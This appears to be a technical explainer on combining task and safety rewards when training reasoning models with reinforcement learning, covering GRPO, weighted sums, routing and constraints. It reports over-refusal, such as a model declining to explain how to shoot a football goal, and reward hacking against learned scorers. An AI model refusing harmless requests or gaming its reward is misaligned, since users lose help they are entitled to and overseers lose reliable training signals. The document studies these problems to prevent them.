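# Combining safety and task rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning models: weighted sums, routing, gating and constraints

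## Reasoning rewards, safety rewards and the ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. AI developers use this method to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Most of the reward in such training comes from checking answers to mathematics and programming problems. Developers usually also want the model to refuse harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email or explaining how to make a poison. This requires a second score, which must be combined with the first during training. A developer can add the two with fixed weights, choose between them by type of prompt, apply the safety score only when a classifier raises a flag, or set a limit on harm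 and use the training algorithm to find the penalty that enforces it.

### Scoring responses

The model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. At each step, the algorithm draws some prompts, samples several responses to each from the policy, scores them and updates the policy.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran code against test cases. A second reward covered formatting. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A *task reward* is a score for doing what the prompt asks, and in reasoning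 training it usually comes from checks like those DeepSeek used for answers and code.

A test suite can't decide whether a reply to a dangerous request is harmful, so a second neural network, called a reward model, normally scores the reply. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with an earlier DeepSeek model picking the better of each pair, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary. A *safety reward* is higher when a response gives less harmful help. A cost model is the same kind of network with the sign reversed, so its output, the *cost*, is higher when a response is more harmful. Developers use a cost model when they want to limit harm rather than trade it off against other goods.

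Over a long training run, the policy can drift towards responses that a learned scorer rates highly but that aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models on reasoning prompts, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Rewards do not reach the policy raw. The algorithm first asks whether a response did better than expected, and the answer to that question is the *advantage*. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains another network, often about as large as the policy, just to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. If the $G$ responses earn rewards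 $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model attempts one problem four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These advantages scale how much the update raises or lowers each response's probability. GRPO also clips the update to limit how much a single step changes those probabilities.

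When all four attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens as easily with safety prompts as with mathematics problems. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small vision-language model to decline harmful requests. Of 598 candidate prompts, Han kept the 130 for which the starting model's four sampled responses included both harmful and harmless ones.

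Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The division can also cancel a weight that a developer has placed on the safety reward.

The other standard ingredient is a leash. The run maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

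where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference model, usually the one the run started from, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the two spread their probabilities differently. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO puts this term directly in the loss, outside the reward, so it leaves the advantages alone. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. For R1-Zero DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which slows drift but puts no fixed limit on how far the policy can travel from where it began.

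### Why add a safety reward

Checking a model's mathematics answers doesn't show how it handles harmful requests. Researchers disagree more about whether reasoning training makes a model less safe, and the answer may depend on the kind of training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous questions. The rate was 16.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 60.4% for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on top of it. But s1.1-32B learned to reason through supervised training, in which a model imitates written examples, rather than through reinforcement learning.

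Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, instead trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning with answer checks. Reasoning improved, while safety held steady or got better on five sets of harmful prompts. They also prove that, under the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each way of responding by $\exp(g/\beta)$, where $g$ is its chance of success. This reweighting does not change average safety if success and safety are statistically independent across those ways of responding.

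The proof treats each prompt independently, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on algebra can change replies about explosives. Where independence fails, the authors use a bound that depends on how far the policy has moved, and a small $\beta$ permits a lot of movement. Even if the result holds in full, it only preserves the safety a model already has. A developer who starts with a model that helps with half of all harmful requests needs a training signal that reduces that rate.

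### The safety tax

That push can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues named this loss the *safety tax*. After s1.1-32B had been trained to reason, they trained it for five more passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. SafeChain pairs harmful questions with long reasoning and a safe answer. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, pairs every harmful question with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Accuracy below is the average over AIME 2024, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500.

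| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.09 points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The trade-off also varied by model. On LIMO-32B, another reasoning model with the same base, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points, and the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

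These figures come from supervised training done after reasoning training had finished, on data that included no mathematics, but they are cited as though they measured the performance lost to safety training in general. Huang and colleagues say the finding may or may not carry over to reinforcement learning. It does not show how much performance is lost when one run uses task and safety rewards together.

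Safety training may reduce reasoning accuracy less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that fine-tuning lowers accuracy because the model learns to imitate text unlike its own. Fine-tuning s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and it still gave safe responses to 96.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 99.5% without the rewriting. In reinforcement learning the policy writes all its own training responses, so most of the loss from this source should disappear.

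Another source of the tax would remain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as $\max(0,\ J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta))$, where $J_r$ is average reasoning reward, $\theta_0$ the parameters before safety training and $\theta$ those after it. They then analyse a single joint update, in which the safety reward and the task reward each give a direction for moving the parameters. If the two directions partly oppose each other, following the safety direction lowers reasoning reward, roughly in proportion to how much they conflict. This argument applies to any method that trains by gradients, including reinforcement learning.

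The measured effects so far are small and do not quite agree. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B with rewards for safety and format only, and reasoning accuracy rose from 44.95% to 45.7%. Sun and colleagues ran GRPO with a single safe-or-unsafe reward on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the average over mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5% to 61.75% at 7 billion parameters and from 73.35% to 72.49% at 14 billion. The loss in these runs therefore ranged from zero to about four points, far below thirty. Neither experiment included a task reward, which might have offset the loss or conflicted with the safety reward.

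### Four designs on two prompts

Suppose a training batch contains two prompts. In one, the user asks how many divisors 360 has (24). In the other, the user asks for a phishing email that imitates a particular bank. Let the task reward $T$ be 1 when a response fulfills the request and 0 otherwise, so the finished phishing email scores 1. Let the safety reward $S$ be 0 for a harmless response and −1 for a fully harmful one, and let the cost $C$ equal $-S$. The four designs then assign rewards as follows.

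| Design | Reward for a response | Answer "24" | Wrong answer | Phishing email | Refusal to write it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w_T T + w_S S$ | $w_T$ | 0 | $w_T - w_S$ | 0 |
| Routing | $T$ on task prompts, $S$ on safety prompts | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gating | $T + g\,w_S S$, with $g = 1$ if flagged, else 0 | 1 | 0 | $1 - w_S$ if flagged, 1 if missed | 0 |
| Constraint | $T - \lambda C$, with $\lambda$ set by the budget $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \varepsilon$ | 1 | 0 | $1 - \lambda$ | 0 |

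A *weighted sum* adds the two rewards with fixed weights on every prompt. The refusal scores higher than the phishing email only if $w_S$ is larger than $w_T$. With weights of 1 for the task and 0.5 for safety, the email earns 0.5 and the refusal earns 0, so training teaches the model to write phishing emails. Many reasoning runs avoid this problem because a harmful request has no answer to check, so $T$ is 0 for every response and the safety term alone ranks them. On the divisor problem, the safety term should not affect the ranking, since both answers are harmless. But real safety scorers are noisy, and a weighted sum adds that noise to the mathematics reward.

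*Routing* chooses the reward by the category of the prompt. The refusal now earns the higher reward whatever the weights, and the safety scorer is not applied to the divisor problem. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used the answer check for reasoning prompts and either the helpfulness or the safety reward for each general prompt, depending on which dataset it came from. Routing relies on correct labels, so if the phishing request is in the helpfulness dataset, responses to it are never scored for safety.

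*Gating* keeps the task reward and applies the safety term only when a classifier flags the prompt or the response. A false alarm on the divisor problem does little harm, because a correct solution has a safety reward of 0 anyway. A miss is worse, because the email then gets the full task reward and the refusal gets none.

A *constraint* replaces the safety weight with a limit. The developer sets a budget $\varepsilon$, the highest average cost the run should allow, and the algorithm maximizes task reward subject to it. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that rises while average cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. If the average cost is 0.30 and the budget is 0.05, $\lambda$ rises, and once it passes 1 the refusal outscores the email. At any one moment this is a weighted sum with weights 1 and $\lambda$, but the developer chooses the budget rather than $\lambda$.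 Han argues for budgets because deployers think in rates, such as helping with at most a few percent of harmful requests, and they can't tell what rate a weight will produce until someone has trained a model with it and measured the result.

These designs can also be combined. Han's own run routes the basic reward by whether a prompt is harmful or benign, then applies two multipliers, one for harm and one for needless refusals.

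### Harm, over-refusal and accuracy

Judging any of these designs takes three measurements. The *harmful-response rate* is the share of harmful test prompts for which a judge, usually another model, labels the model's response harmful. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Reasoning accuracy* is the share of correct answers on problems held out from training. Small differences in accuracy mean little on a test like AIME, which has thirty questions, because each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

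Over-refusal belongs on the list because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero. Safety training can make models refuse many more harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues found that DirectRefusal raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 83.6% on Qwen3-0.6B. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a rise from 1.6% to 36.4% on the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation after training with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning.

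The reward can discourage needless refusal. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a response earns its single point only if it is safe and meets a condition against needless refusal. Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts with rewards for answering them, and average over-refusal on three tests fell from 47.67% to 22.33%, while the safety score fell from 98.99% to 96.05%.

An over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without the harm rate for the same model. For STAR-1 on that same 7-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues measured 30% over-refusal on XSTest, and Lee and colleagues measured 2.4%. Lee and colleagues' version probably refused less because its safety training had little effect. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, it still gave harmful responses 48% of the time, while Sun and colleagues' version gave safe responses about 99% of the time. The training may have had so little effect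 because Lee and colleagues trained only small adapter layers.

Averaging the measures can also hide changes in individual ones. Lee and colleagues report a "safety average" of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate, where lower is better. On Qwen3-4B, DirectRefusal lowered all three harmful-response rates, but the average worsened from 22.58% to 26.11% because over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 32%.

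## Setting a fixed weighted sum

The weighted sum $R = w_T T + w_S S$ is the easiest of the four designs to build. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, call fixed weights the prevailing practice for runs with several rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the training of Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 as one example, combining answer checks, a learned reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight. To add a safety reward in the same way, a developer has to put the rewards on one scale, choose weights, train models with several settings and keep one model.

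### Weights as exchange rates

Weights are hard to compare unless the rewards share a scale. The tool-calling models that He and colleagues trained had a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. With equal weights, correctness can change the total reward by six points, and formatting by only one. The usual fix is to rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1. The emotion-recognition model in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) had six rewards on that scale, with weights from 0.5 for formatting to 4.0 for accuracy. Even on a shared scale, a safety scorer that rates nearly every response between 0.85 and 0.95 uses only a tenth of its range, so it will influence training less than its weight suggests.

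When the safety and task rewards share a scale, their weights set how much harm offsets a correct answer. Only the ratio of the weights matters in GRPO, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. So let $w_T = 1$ and $w_S = w$. At $w = 2$, the penalty for one fully harmful response cancels the reward for two correct answers. A response that fulfills the request but is half as harmful as possible scores $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, the same as a harmless response that fails. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that when GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, any two responses with the same total get the same advantage if the other responses in the group stay the same.

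The mix of prompts changes the rate too. Suppose a share $q$ of the training prompts are harmful requests with no answer to check, and the rest are mathematics problems. The average reward is then

$$(1-q)\cdot\text{accuracy} \;-\; q\,w\cdot\text{harm}$$

and one point of harm costs as much as $wq/(1-q)$ points of accuracy. With $w = 2$ and one harmful request in every ten prompts, that is 0.22 points, far from the 2 that the developer wrote down. GRPO's normalization can shift the rate again, and on prompts where only the safety reward varies it cancels $w$ altogether.

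### Sweeping the weights

Developers can't tell from a weight what harm rate it will produce, so they run a sweep. They might train with $w$ at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, measure harm, over-refusal and reasoning accuracy for each model, and discard any model that another one beats on every measure. The remaining models form the Pareto front, where improving one measure means giving up some of another. A sensible way to choose among them is to set tolerable rates of harm and over-refusal and take the most accurate model within those limits. This amounts to setting a budget after training, but it requires several runs. The number of runs grows quickly with more rewards, since trying five settings for each of two weights takes 25.

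Reducing the weight on the accuracy reward does not necessarily lower accuracy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, 0.334 or 0.25 and split the remainder between the other two. With GRPO, accuracy was 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7%, and average response length was 701, 687 and 650 tokens.

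Lu and colleagues also report a second set of runs with the same three weightings, apparently with a different learning-rate schedule and with GRPO's clipping switched off in practice. Responses in these runs averaged 831, 861 and 842 tokens. Changing the training settings moved average response length by at least 130 tokens, while changing the weights moved it by at most 51. A developer who adjusts the optimizer after sweeping the weights may therefore have to repeat the sweep.

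### Equal weights

Developers can avoid a sweep over the weights by setting them all to 1. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 6,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or rude replies. A small scoring network rated each response from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and GRPO maximized the sum of the four scores. The average safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.62 to 0.82 for the 7-billion model and from 0.67 to 0.85 for the 14-billion model. The other three scores also rose, but by less.

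The network that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so the scores would have risen even if the models had only learned to exploit its mistakes. A small human comparison suggests the improvement was at least partly real. For 100 prompts, three annotators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's response in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%. Li and colleagues did not test mathematics or try other weights.

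Even with equal weights, high scores on the other three scales can make up for a low safety score, because safety is only a quarter of the total. Suppose a polite, detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 on each of the other scales and 0.1 on safety, for a total of 2.8. A curt refusal that scores 0.6 for politeness, 0.6 for meaningfulness, 0.4 for actionability and 1.0 for safety totals 2.6, so training favors the dangerous answer. Li and colleagues call their choice of equal weights "somewhat arbitrary". They planned to raise the safety weight if the trained model failed a final check on highly sensitive prompts, but it passed.

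They also argue that scoring the four qualities separately kept them in balance. When they trained a network to predict the combined score directly, the smallest model refused a little too often and its meaningfulness score fell by 0.02. This is weak evidence, because a change that small could easily come from different errors in the two scoring networks or from chance in a single run. GRPO also receives one number per response either way, so the separate scores gave it no extra information about trade-offs.

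### Weights fitted to a ranking

OpenAI researchers had earlier derived weights from the ranking of responses they wanted. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of roughly 20 features. Most of these features are a language model grader's estimates of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it contains disallowed content". Written rules rank responses by which statements are true of them. When the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a response with disallowed content.

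Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then chose the weights that minimize the average, over pairs of responses to the same prompt, of

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(\text{worse}) - R(\text{better})\bigr)$$

This loss reaches zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher. For the phishing prompt with a task weight of 1, the refusal scores 0 and the email scores $1 - w_S$, so the loss is $\max(0,\, 2 - w_S)$ and any safety weight of 2 or more brings it to zero. Because $R$ includes the helpfulness score, the fit also adjusts for differences in scale. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and developers can check the rankings on held-out responses before starting reinforcement learning.

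Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with weights set by hand on a mid-sized chat model. For the hand-set version, they scored an ideal response +1, a response with disallowed content −1 and everything else in between, then multiplied the scores by ten. The paper's appendix appears to swap the column headings for unsafe responses and over-refusal, so the figures below follow its text.

| Safety weights | Unsafe responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Refusals in the ideal style (%) |
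|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the ranking | 5.5 | 6.3 | 76.7 |
| Set by hand | 3.8 | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Set by hand, times ten | 1.4 | 12.3 | 67.5 |

Increasing the weight tenfold removed well over half of the remaining unsafe responses. It may also have increased over-refusal, but each over-refusal figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the change could be noise. The largest effect was on the style of refusals, which few people would have predicted from the change in weight. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, the balance between safety and over-refusal also changed.

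Fitting did not visibly hurt general ability. On GPQA, OpenAI's large model scored 38.8% with the rule-based reward and 38.5% without it. But these were chat models trained on human preferences, and no part of the reward checked answers to mathematics problems. The method is also limited for reasoning runs, because a ranking only compares responses to the same prompt. It can ensure that the refusal scores higher than the phishing email, but it doesn't determine how much mathematics accuracy to give up for a lower harm rate. A developer would still have to sweep the overall strength of the safety term to find out.

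### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight, fitted or not, does not adjust as the rewards change. An example from He and colleagues has four responses to one prompt. The model has almost mastered one reward, which now varies by about 0.03 from noise alone. It has barely begun to learn the other, on which one response scores 0.04 and the rest score 0. When the two rewards are summed, the noise happens to cancel this progress, so the response that improved gets an advantage of 0, while one that was only lucky on the first reward gets +1.63.

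One remedy is to weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This weight shrinks as the reward nears its maximum. The method raised tool-calling accuracy only slightly, from 32.55% to 33.53% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 36.27% to 36.35% on a 3-billion-parameter one.

This rule gives a safety reward less weight as the model becomes safer. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and the model solves half its tasks. When half of its responses are safe, the two rewards get equal weight. When 96% are safe, the safety reward's share drops to 17%. A phishing email that earns the full task reward then scores 0.83, while refusing to write it scores 0.17. The safety weight recovers only once harmful responses become common again. The method from He and colleagues lets developers multiply each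 reward's weight by a fixed priority, but to keep the refusal ahead, the safety reward's priority would have to exceed 5 when 96% of responses are safe and 10 when 99% are.

Lu and colleagues update the weights from gradients instead. At each step they compute

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp(\eta I_i/\mu), \qquad I_i = \Bigl\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Bigr\rangle$$

and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Here $\nabla J_i$ is the direction that improves reward $i$, while $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed of the updates. A reward gains weight when its gradient is large or agrees with the others. On the same mathematics task, GRPO with this rule matched the best fixed weighting's accuracy of 83.6% and cut responses to 650 tokens, from between 831 and 861. The rule also gave better trade-offs on a database-coding task with separate rewards for correct results and for resistance to injection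 attacks. But the gains were limited on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which shorter answers really were less accurate. That is discouraging for safety, since a developer worries about the weights mainly when the rewards conflict.

With only a task reward and a safety reward, both values of $I_i$ contain the same term for how well the two gradients agree, which cancels in the ratio of the weights. The reward with the larger gradient therefore gains weight, and a nearly satisfied safety reward usually has the smaller gradient.

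Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also describe their weights as dynamic, but the exchange rate stays where the developer put it. They normalize each reward within its group and multiply the result by $w_k\sigma_k / \sum_l w_l\sigma_l$, where $\sigma_k$ is that reward's standard deviation. The $\sigma_k$ in the numerator undoes the normalization, which leaves

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

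with $R$ the ordinary fixed sum. The formula differs from standard GRPO only in its divisor, which is larger when the rewards conflict and so makes the update smaller.

That change still helped. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with a second reward for staying under a length limit, and averaged the models' accuracy over five tests.

| Training | 4B accuracy (%) | 4B within limit (%) | 8B accuracy (%) | 8B within limit (%) |
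|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 39.91 | 77.84 | 52.57 | 63.47 |
| Fixed sum | 38.99 | 96.39 | 46.26 | 98.71 |
| *DVAO* | 42.19 | 99.91 | 47.49 | 99.92 |

On the larger model, adding the length reward as a fixed sum lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, and the new divisor recovered only 1.2 of them. Length is easier to measure than harm, so this result is weak evidence about the size of a safety tax. It does show that adding a second reward can lower accuracy substantially, even when both rewards come from simple automatic checks.

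*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead adjusts advantages according to how saturated each reward is. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) shifts weight towards whichever task currently has the lowest reward, and in its strictest form gives that task all the weight. For a model that solves 40% of its mathematics problems and answers 96% of harmful requests safely, the strict form would put all the weight on mathematics. None of these methods lets a developer directly specify a tolerable rate of harm.

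### Trade-offs that no weight selects

A common theoretical objection is that no fixed weight can produce certain good models. Suppose a developer could train any of three policies and scores each as accuracy minus $w$ times harm, both in percentage points.

| Policy | Accuracy | Harm | Score at $w=0.5$ | Score at $w=0.625$ | Score at $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
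| B | 73 | 10 | 68.0 | 66.75 | 65.0 |
| C | 70 | 4 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 66.8 |

A has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is below 0.625, and C has the highest when $w$ is above it. B never has the highest, because it beats A only when $w$ is above 0.7 and beats C only when $w$ is below 0.5. Yet neither A nor C is better than B on both measures, and a developer who can accept 10% harm would want B. Sweeping the weight would instead lead that developer to C, which is three points less accurate than B.

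Lu and colleagues explain the problem geometrically, plotting each policy by its accuracy and harm. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximizing the sum means sliding that line outwards to the last achievable point. B lies in a dent, slightly inside the line from A to C, so whatever the slope, the sliding line reaches A or C after it has passed B. A curve with such a dent is called non-convex.

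One reply is that B was never the best choice, because a mixture of A and C does better. The developer can send each conversation to A with probability 37.5% and to C otherwise. Average harm is then $0.375 \times 20 + 0.625 \times 4 = 10\%$, the same as B's, and average accuracy is $0.375 \times 80 + 0.625 \times 70 = 73.75\%$, which is higher than B's. Mixing two policies can produce any point on the straight line between them, so once mixtures count as policies, the trade-off curve is concave, with no dents.

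The arithmetic is right, but serving this mixture means keeping two trained models, and its average harm rate doesn't show how vulnerable it is to repeated attempts. Someone who sends the same harmful request in five separate conversations has about a 90% chance of reaching A at least once.

A single network could in principle blend A and C, since a blend of their response probabilities is also a policy, with accuracy and harm that are weighted averages of theirs. However, training adjusts a network's parameters, and averaging the parameters of A and C does not average their response probabilities. Gradient updates may never reach the blend, even if the network could represent it. The reward also provides no incentive to blend, because A, C and every blend of them score the same at $w = 0.625$, and at any other weight either A or C scores higher than every blend.

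The KL penalty helps here, because it rewards staying close to the reference model and so favors intermediate policies. Suppose the reference model writes the phishing email half the time. Under the objective $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{KL}$, with the email worth $1 - w$ and the refusal worth 0, the best policy writes the email with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl((w-1)/\beta\bigr)}$$

The harm rate falls smoothly as $w$ rises, so every rate between 0 and 100% has a weight that produces it. That weight is hard to find because most of the drop happens over a narrow range. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, harm falls from 20% to 4% as $w$ goes from 1.055 to 1.127. With R1-Zero's 0.001, the same drop happens between 1.0014 and 1.0032. A sweep that tried weights of 0.5 and 2 would produce one model that nearly always writes the email and one that nearly never does. Across a set of real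 prompts, the harm rate would fall more gradually, because prompts differ in how harmful and how useful a full answer is, so the drop would happen at a different weight for each.

Changing the weights during training doesn't solve this problem. If the weights settle and training converges, the final model still maximizes a fixed weighted sum, at least compared with models with nearby parameters. Lu and colleagues got better Pareto fronts by changing the weights than by fixing them, but they built those fronts from checkpoints saved during training. They also tried only three fixed weightings, which is too few to tell whether fixed weights missed some points because the front curves inward there or because the right weights weren't tried.

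## Giving each prompt category its own reward

With a weighted sum, a developer has to decide how much harm a correct answer can offset. Routing avoids that decision on any single prompt because it scores all responses to the prompt with the same kind of reward. DeepSeek routed rewards in the last stage of training R1, and at least four research groups have since trained open models this way and measured their safety, refusals and accuracy.

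### How a routed run works

The developer first puts every training prompt in a category, usually according to the dataset it came from, and gives each category $c$ a reward $R_c$. At each step the algorithm draws a batch that mixes the categories, scores each prompt's group of responses with that category's reward only, and makes one update from the whole batch. If $q_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$ and $J_c$ is the average reward on them, the run maximizes

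$$J = \sum_c q_c\, J_c$$

Within a prompt, this objective never compares a correct answer with a harmful one. It compares the phishing email only with refusals and other emails, and the answer 24 only with wrong answers. The safety and task rewards still affect the same parameters, because both groups of responses contribute to the same update.

### What sets the balance

Multiplying the safety reward by five has no effect in GRPO, because group normalization cancels the factor. To make the model safer, a developer has to change the share of safety prompts or weight their loss after normalization, which has much the same effect.

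A category's share of the prompts can differ a lot from its share of the update, because a group of responses that all get the same reward adds nothing to the update. Suppose a quarter of the prompts are harmful requests and the rest are mathematics problems. Half of the mathematics groups contain both right and wrong answers, but only a tenth of the harmful-request groups contain both safe and harmful responses. Mathematics groups that contribute to the update then make up 37.5% of the batch, and harmful-request groups that contribute make up 2.5%. The ratio is 15 to 1 among contributing groups, compared with 3 to 1 among prompts.

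This matters less if the other safety groups are uniform because all their responses are already safe. If the mathematics updates make harmful responses more common, more safety groups become mixed and the safety gradient grows again. A single harmful response among eight gets an advantage of −2.65, and no task reward offsets it. Uniformly harmful groups are a bigger problem because they contribute no safety gradient. In either case, the developer can't predict the final harm rate from the prompt shares and has to train models to measure it.

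In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt category its own reward, using a method they call TARS. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, setting the harmful share to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. As the harmful share rose, the models resisted more attacks, but they also refused more harmless XSTest prompts and produced shorter reasoning. The share is therefore a setting to tune by trying a range of values, much like a weight.

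When training used only harmful prompts, the safety reward quickly reached its maximum and responses became much shorter. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model trained this way reasoned that instructions might be risky and declined to give any. The safety reward did not discourage this, because a refusal is never harmful.

### Separate rewards or one preference score

For harmful prompts, TARS bases the reward on $s$, the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives the answer across categories such as violence and harassment. The reward is 1 if $s$ is below 0.1 and $1-s$ otherwise, so a refusal and a helpful but harmless reply can both receive the full reward. For harmless prompts, a general preference model rates from 0 to 1 how well the answer serves the request. For both kinds of prompt, a response in the wrong format receives a reward of 0.

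Half of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. Language models wrote them by turning harmful prompts into harmless ones. Kim and colleagues found that including these prompts reduced refusals while keeping safety about the same. They saw this improvement in the models trained with harmful-prompt shares of 50%, 70% and 90%.

They also used the preference model on harmful prompts, to test whether two rewards were needed. These models lay close to the same trade-off curve between safety and refusals, but covered a smaller range of it. Separate rewards therefore let a developer reach safer models by accepting more refusals, but did not clearly give a safer model at the same refusal rate. This modest benefit makes sense if the preference model already gives low scores to harmful answers, as one trained on human preferences often will.

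The experiment doesn't establish how routing affects reasoning, because no part of the reward checked whether answers were correct. With equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, TARS scored slightly above the original model on GPQA and MATH-500 and slightly below it on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But the original model had only 1.5 billion parameters and no reasoning training, so it had little mathematical ability to lose.

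### Accuracy without a task reward

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on two models that already reason well. Their method, SARA, uses 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. On harmful prompts the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{cot}}\,R_{\text{SA}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{ans}}$$

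where $R_{\text{cot}}$ and $R_{\text{ans}}$ are a classifier's safety scores for the reasoning and the final answer. $R_{\text{SA}}$ rewards the model for noticing the harm early. If the fifth of 20 sentences is the first to recognize the harmful intent and turn away from it, then $R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - 4/20 = 0.8$. On harmless prompts, a judge gives 1 for a fully helpful response and 0 for a complete refusal.

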